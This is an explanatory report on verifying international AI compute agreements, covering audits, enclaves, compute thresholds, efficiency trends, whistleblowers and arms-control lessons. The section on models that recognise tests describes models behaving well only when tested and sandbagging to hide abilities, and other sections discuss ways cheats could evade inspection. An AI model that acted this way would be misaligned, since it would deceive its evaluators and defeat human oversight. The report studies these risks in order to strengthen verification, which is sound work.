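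Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. It used an Amazon enclave without AI chips, which made it slow and expensive. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary AI chip. (They give the ratio as 21.7, which matches their figure for the same processors without the enclave.) They expect the overhead to fall to about fivefold with AI chips that support enclaves. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% for the H100.

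The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed copy. It answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. An enclave can certify that it made the compressed copy from the original, but not that the two behave alike. An operator who offers the full model but certifies the compressed copy has again tested something slightly different from what customers use.

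Even if the record is secure, the stated result also has a margin of error. The compressed model gave toxic answers in 12 of one benchmark's 500 cases, or 2.4%. Chance alone could shift that figure by about 1.3 percentage points either way, so checking whether the model met a 3% limit would require a larger test.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how strong a conclusion an audit can support. The audits cover a company's practices as well as its models. The costs are the group's own rough estimates.

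| Level | Length and cost | Typical access | What it can miss | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment | Boundary |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Undeclared training runs, sophisticated fraud | Mostly boundary |
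| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or with hardware before delivery | On-site |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything, with unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | On-site |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. Starting at AAL-2, they confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, and they repeat a sample of the company's own tests to check the reported results. So most of what an inspector would want to know about an evaluation requires at least AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027,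 if large investments began soon.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the example run's 216 million chip-hours cost about $430 million, and a $4 million audit would add less than 1%. Developers may be more reluctant to give outsiders that much access than to pay for the audit.

### How hard the evaluators tried

Brundage and colleagues' example of a typical AAL-1 finding is that a three-week evaluation produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Evaluators could reach this finding because the model is harmless, or because they ran out of time or ideas while testing a dangerous one.

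Suppose that one in 100,000 attempts gets dangerous instructions out of a model. An evaluator who makes 10,000 attempts has only a

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 10%

chance of seeing it happen. If users make 10 million such attempts after the release, they will succeed about 100 times.

Making more attempts isn't enough, because evaluators may also be able to raise a model's success rate substantially by giving it tools, letting it reason for longer or fine-tuning it on similar tasks. Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to test versions without safeguards, since users may later find a way around them. A test result is therefore a lower limit on what a model can do, but applying a safety rule usually requires an upper limit.

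An inspector can verify much of what went into a test. An enclave could sign a record of the number of attempts and the amount of computation, and the evaluators could report their working hours, their methods and the access they received. But nobody knows how much testing is enough. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the science needed to say when a system has been tested enough doesn't exist yet, and would need rebuilding as models improve.

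An inspector could at least test the evaluators' skill. Under supervision, the operator would train a copy of the model to hide a known ability and mix that copy with ordinary ones. The evaluators would then have to find the altered copy. Success would show that they can uncover that kind of hidden ability, though perhaps not others.

Nuclear laboratories check themselves in a similar way, using reference samples of known composition, but their task is easier than an AI evaluator's because a uranium particle contains the same isotopes whoever measures it. If two laboratories get clearly different isotope ratios from the same particle, at least one has made a mistake. Each laboratory can also state the smallest trace its instruments can detect. Inspectors can still miss material by sampling the wrong wall, so their effort also matters. But two AI evaluators can honestly report different abilities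 for the same model because one wrote better prompts, and neither can say how much they both missed.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also react to being tested, unlike a uranium particle in a laboratory. It reads every test question and may notice that the question comes from a test. Confidential computing doesn't prevent this, because it hides the questions from the operator but not from the model.

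Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human readers. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and are unlikely to be worse at this.

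Recognition makes a test misleading if the model then behaves differently. Suppose that a model acts harmfully in 5% of a certain kind of conversation, but recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. The evaluators will measure

0.20 × 5% = 1%,

a fifth of the true rate. Asking more questions of the same kind will only make them more confident in the wrong number. A model could also hide a dangerous ability by giving poor answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

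An operator might train a model to behave differently when it is being tested. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives this risk as a reason to keep test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could teach the model to underperform or behave safely on exactly those tasks. Secrecy helps less if the model has learned what tests look like in general, which could also happen without anyone intending it.

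Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, and at AAL-2 Brundage and colleagues would have them look inside the model for signs of sandbagging. Evaluators could also compare test results with real use. An enclave could run the same scoring program on a random sample of customers' conversations and report only the total, so that no person reads them. In the example above, 500 such conversations would contain about 25 harmful ones, against about five in 500 test conversations, a difference too large to be chance. But this comparison is possible only after the model is released, which is too late for a rule that requires a reliable test beforehand.

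## What outside inspection cannot establish

With perfect instruments, an inspector could know the exact number of operations in every declared run but still not know how capable the models were or whether somebody had trained another one elsewhere. States may also refuse the access that the instruments need. Better equipment would solve many of an inspector's other problems. A tamper-proof counter in every chip would reduce the error in the compute balance, and recordings from real sites would show how often a power meter raises false alarms.

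### The same ability with fewer operations

Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so each year they need fewer operations to train a model of the same ability. A fixed compute threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models, even if inspectors enforce it perfectly.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) collects some of the lower ones. In one, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the required operations halve every 8.4 months. Another, based on the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test, is a 3.22-fold improvement per year after allowing for better hardware, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold per year, with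 an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At the high end, MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines training compute with scores on a capability index.

If the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, it falls tenfold in

1 ÷ log₁₀(r) years.

After that time, a run of 10^25 operations can produce what used to take 10^26.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Time until 10^25 operations do the work of 10^26 |
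|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 28 months |
| Price of running open models | 3.2-fold | 24 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Epoch AI's range | 2-fold to 50-fold | 40 to 7 months |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | 60-fold | 7 months |

If the guess of a tenfold yearly gain in training efficiency is right, an ability that took 10^26 training operations when California adopted its threshold in September 2025 took only 10^25 a year later.

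All these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI points out that developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, and that models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, which makes long trends hard to measure. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is almost six years older but doesn't look very different in design. Better data may explain much of the gap. Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. In one comparison, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues, small hidden runs benefit less than the estimates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of California's threshold.

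Regulators can lower the threshold as methods improve, but smaller runs are easier to hide. In Parshall's calculation for hidden sites of 16 chips, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations raises the number of random visits inspectors need from 5,300 to 48,200. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could ever train a catastrophically dangerous model.

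States could also try to slow the improvement by restricting research, as the draft treaty would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or about 10^21 operations, which eight H100s could perform in four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need larger clusters, which are easier to detect.

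### Gains that need no large training run

A developer can also make a model more capable after pretraining, or without much pretraining of its own. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. On some benchmarks, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement as the Transformer. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

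Distillation can save even more computation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% of the computation to train. At the same ratio, a student of the 3.1 × 10^26-operation example model would need about 9.3 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models. If the teacher belongs to another company, the accounts of the student's developer won't include the operations used to train the teacher.

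Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which a limit on training doesn't restrict.

Better rules could deal with some of this, because all of it takes chip time. California's total already includes reinforcement learning, and a balance of all chip-hours would also cover generating answers to train a student model. Barnett similarly argues that if longer reasoning becomes dangerous only with a great deal of computation, it may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

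That reply is weaker once a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The trillion-weight example model would fit on 16 H100s in a compressed format, so inspectors would have to watch clusters they have little chance of finding. Barnett therefore thinks preventing the training of such models would be far cheaper than controlling their use.

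### What the computation is for

Even a perfect recording of what the chips computed would not reveal how the operator intends to use the results, because the same model can often do both permitted and forbidden work.

Other technologies share this problem. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit the military ones without losing the civilian ones. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses their work to contrast missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI chip cluster is conspicuous like a silo but has as many uses as a fermenter. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out that chemical weapons inspectors can look for sarin, which has no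 civilian use, while AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

Checking the training data for things like code that attacks computers would help in some cases. But a model that finds flaws for software owners to fix can find the same flaws for an attacker.

The best solution is to write rules that don't depend on purpose. The IAEA can measure how much uranium a state has and how enriched it is without knowing what its leaders intend. Inspectors can likewise check a rule about computing operations, chips or test scores without knowing a developer's intent, but such a rule will restrict some harmless projects and miss some harmful ones.

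### One open route is enough

To enforce a ban on large training runs, inspectors have to watch every way of carrying one out, whereas a cheat needs only one that they watch badly. Additional checks on the same route do help. If they work independently and detect the cheat with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The probabilities in this table are invented:

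| Route | Checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Secret run on declared chips | Sensors 80%, memory snapshots 50%, whistleblowers 40% | 94% |
| Hidden data centre | Intelligence services 30%, whistleblowers 40% | 58% |
| Chips that the agreement doesn't cover | Whistleblowers 10% | 10% |

The agreement has only a 10% chance of catching a well-informed cheat. Better sensors that caught 99% of secret runs would, together with the other checks, raise the chance of catching a secret run to 99.7%, but the overall chance would stay at 10%. The checks may also fail together. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens the whistleblower programme on all three routes to cheating.

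Nobody knows how serious the last route is. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only specialised AI chips and leave it to later research whether consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement. Barnett notes that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in military data centres, in which case even an honest state can't prove that it is complying.

A state cannot prove that it has deleted a dangerous model, because another copy of the weights may exist elsewhere. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

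The nuclear record suggests that a verification system can work without completely closing every route to a violation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed non-proliferation treaties, arms limits between the superpowers and nuclear test bans, and found that the strongest widely used system of each type had no known major failure. Earlier non-proliferation inspections had repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but in each case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. The record contains only a few known attempts at serious violations and would omit any that nobody noticed, but it is still evidence that inspectors can make secret programmes difficult.

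### What people can tell an inspector

An engineer may know things that instruments can't detect, such as what a model is for or that a second site exists. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work as three of their six layers of verification. The first two are relatively simple and have precedents, and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are.

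If each person who knows about a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 300 such people has a 95% chance of exposure, and one with 30 has a 26% chance. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter for frontier AI probably number in the tens of thousands, few enough for intelligence services to notice if some disappeared into a secret programme. But AI systems will probably do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. That would leave fewer people to report a violation, and AI systems are easier to copy and hide than researchers.

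Rewards could make people more willing to come forward. Scher suggests modelling them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The same percentages of California's $1 million maximum penalty would be $100,000–300,000. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, so a much larger reward might be necessary. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter more in a country that punishes them.

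The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for interviews by giving inspectors the right to question staff. Inspectors can compare several people's accounts with each other and the logs. Lie detectors currently add little. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening.

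A tip may not lead to an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" at any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request such inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would require a detector with a low false-alarm rate, or inspectors would spend their time at sites that follow the rules.

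### How likely detection has to be

An inspector doesn't have to catch every violation to deter most of them. Suppose a state would gain G from a secret run that nobody discovers and lose L if it is caught. If P is the chance of being caught, the state can expect

(1 − P) × G − P × L.

Cheating doesn't pay if this is negative, which is the case when

P > G ÷ (G + L), or chance of being caught > gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

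To deter a state, the chance of detection has to exceed 50% if the penalty equals the gain, 10% if the penalty is nine times the gain, and 90% if it is a ninth of the gain. A search for hidden clusters that succeeds 30% of the time will deter a state only if the penalty is more than 2.3 times the gain.

The condition also qualifies the weakest-link argument, because some ways of cheating gain less than others. Training on thousands of consumer graphics chips, for example, might be slow and produce a mediocre model. If the gain were only a twentieth of the penalty, a 5% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. An inspector should therefore strengthen the check whose chance of detection is lowest relative to what the cheat could gain, which may not be the check with the lowest chance of detection.

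Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a more detailed condition for states that might secretly build weapons. Leaving aside that states value later benefits less, it is:

chance that the arming comes to light × value of the agreement ≥ chance that the arming succeeds × benefit of the new weapons − cost of arming.

In their model, the other side always finds out once the arming succeeds and can then withdraw the benefits of the agreement. A state might be able to keep a finished AI model secret, which would make cheating more attractive than the formula implies.

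The gain and the penalty are matters of judgement. If leaders believe that a short lead in AI could become permanent, they may think no realistic penalty would outweigh the gain. With a gain 99 times the penalty, inspectors would need a 99% chance of detecting a violation. Barnett thinks that enforcement might require military force in extreme cases, and that leaders might be unwilling to commit to it. But Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably follow through.

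Detection also has to come early enough for other states to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development while their stock of chips keeps growing. The more chips a country has, the faster it could advance in secret. In Gan's example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years later. Cooperation stays worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9, when the time to catch up falls below 6.9 months and the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than they gain from the agreement. Doubling the cost of monitoring makes the agreement unworkable from the start, while halving it extends cooperation to month 31.8, still short of the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project. Gan's inputs are illustrative, so these figures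 are not forecasts, but the result suggests that states would have to cap the number of chips or keep improving their monitoring during a long pause.

### Evidence that reassures also reveals

An arms control agreement needs monitoring that is likely enough to detect cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the inspecting side gains a large military advantage. Giving inspectors more access could increase the chance of detection, but it also reveals more. Coe and Vaynman argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control.

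Suppose deterring cheating requires a 40% chance of detecting it. Satellites alone provide a 15% chance and full inspections provide 70%, but the inspected state believes that any access that raises the chance above 30% would also let an enemy learn how to attack its bases. No level of access is acceptable to both sides, even if neither intends to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq had no weapons programme to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never fully reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted because inspectors would see the gaps in its own forces. The most successful agreement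 of that time covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help.

Daley applies the argument to an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, each side might need to know how many chips the other has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. That information could reveal how quickly the other country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

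Daley's main claim is that improving one part of verification can make another worse. Better analysis helps inspectors detect forbidden runs, but also helps them extract secrets from the same data. The inspected state therefore shares less, since it also has to consider what future software might find in stored records. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying again.

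Power meter readings at the site boundary that show the rhythm of training also show how long each step takes, when runs start and how often they fail. A better detector would catch more secret runs, but a rival might also learn something from it about the size and progress of the declared ones.

Supporters of verification reply that a trusted cluster can separate evidence from secrets better than a human inspector at a missile base can. Daley calls this separation filterability and wants it to be a design requirement. The inspected side should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. But Daley considers it unproven that this can withstand a hostile state, and notes that even a series of bare compliance reports may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments.

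States have accepted considerable exposure before. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But these inspectors were looking for large missiles, whereas someone who stole a copy of a frontier model would have the product itself.

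### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would require inspections of suspicious sites. Daley recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

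Seismologists could not calculate whether three inspections a year were too few or seven were enough. Suppose that the instruments left 70 events a year unexplained and inspectors chose among them at random. A secret nuclear test would have a 4% chance of being inspected with three visits a year and a 10% chance with seven. If every inspection of a real test exposed it, deterring a single test would require a penalty of about 22 times the gain from testing with three visits, and nine times with seven. Choosing between three and seven therefore meant judging how tempting a secret test was, how severe the punishment would be and how much risk to accept. Each government also had to weigh the extra assurance from more inspections against the extra opportunities for spying.

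Daley argues that science can narrow the range of answers but can't settle what counts as adequate verification. In the test-ban debate, opponents stressed that a state might be able to muffle an explosion, while supporters pointed to how difficult that would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither side's standard followed from the science alone.

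A compute threshold would raise the same question. Parshall's 5,300 random visits over two years give a 95% chance of finding at least one of 131 hidden sites. A 50% chance would take about 1,240 visits, and a 99% chance about 8,100. An opponent of the agreement can always ask for the higher figure. Daley therefore suggests that rivals test possible monitoring systems together before they negotiate, and publish how uncertain the results are without publishing instructions for evasion. Seismologists did something similar in the Group of Scientific Experts, whose methods later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. That work took two decades, and AI negotiators probably have less time.

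### Disagreement over what is achievable

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in each other's compliance by combining their six layers. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but expect that evaders could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid gains in efficiency and distributed training that works almost as well as training at one site. They judge that rules on computation in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about rules for AI-enabled weapons. Both groups are making informed judgements about systems that nobody has built, and neither claims that verification alone would make an agreement wise.

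Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefer coarse rules that simple tools can check. Where technology is missing, Scher and Thiergart rely on access to sites, while Barnett would gather the chips in monitored data centres and ban all training above a threshold. If the monitoring proved untrustworthy, states could switch their chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that they were off. An inspector can check that a chip has no power without learning anything about the models that ran on it. But the owner loses everything the chip could have earned, so states would probably agree to switch chips off only if they were very worried. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues more optimistically that inspectors who can question staff and examine hardware would make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide.

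Critics think the comparison with arms control is mistaken. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability, and the rivalry over it as a competition for chips, factories, talent and energy. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, begin with AI's potential to greatly increase a state's power. If they are right, the gain from cheating would be very large, and inspections would need a very high chance of detecting it.

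The category objection is strong against any plan to measure AI itself but weaker against plans to count chips, which are physical objects and one of the inputs the critics list. Counting chips can still work, but its value depends on how long the count remains a useful guide to what a country can do with them.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one, noting that people who dismiss an "IAEA for AI" usually compare whole institutions. A shared database of public information about AI developers scores high on feasibility because independent researchers could build it without anybody's consent. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre score low because no international body has the power to demand them.

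Andersson Sundén and colleagues also think arms control experience could be useful, but they identify two practical problems. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, a fraction of what AI companies pay. The chemical weapons inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work, but AI changes so much within 6 to 24 months that AI inspectors would have to revise their procedures continually.

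Baker draws a more encouraging lesson from the nuclear case. All the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones, and the superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before they allowed them for long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete verification system for AI, with the legal authority to expand it quickly. Non-proliferation inspectors had decades to make such improvements, but if training efficiency improves tenfold each year, a threshold for AI would be out of date by a factor of 1,000 after three years.
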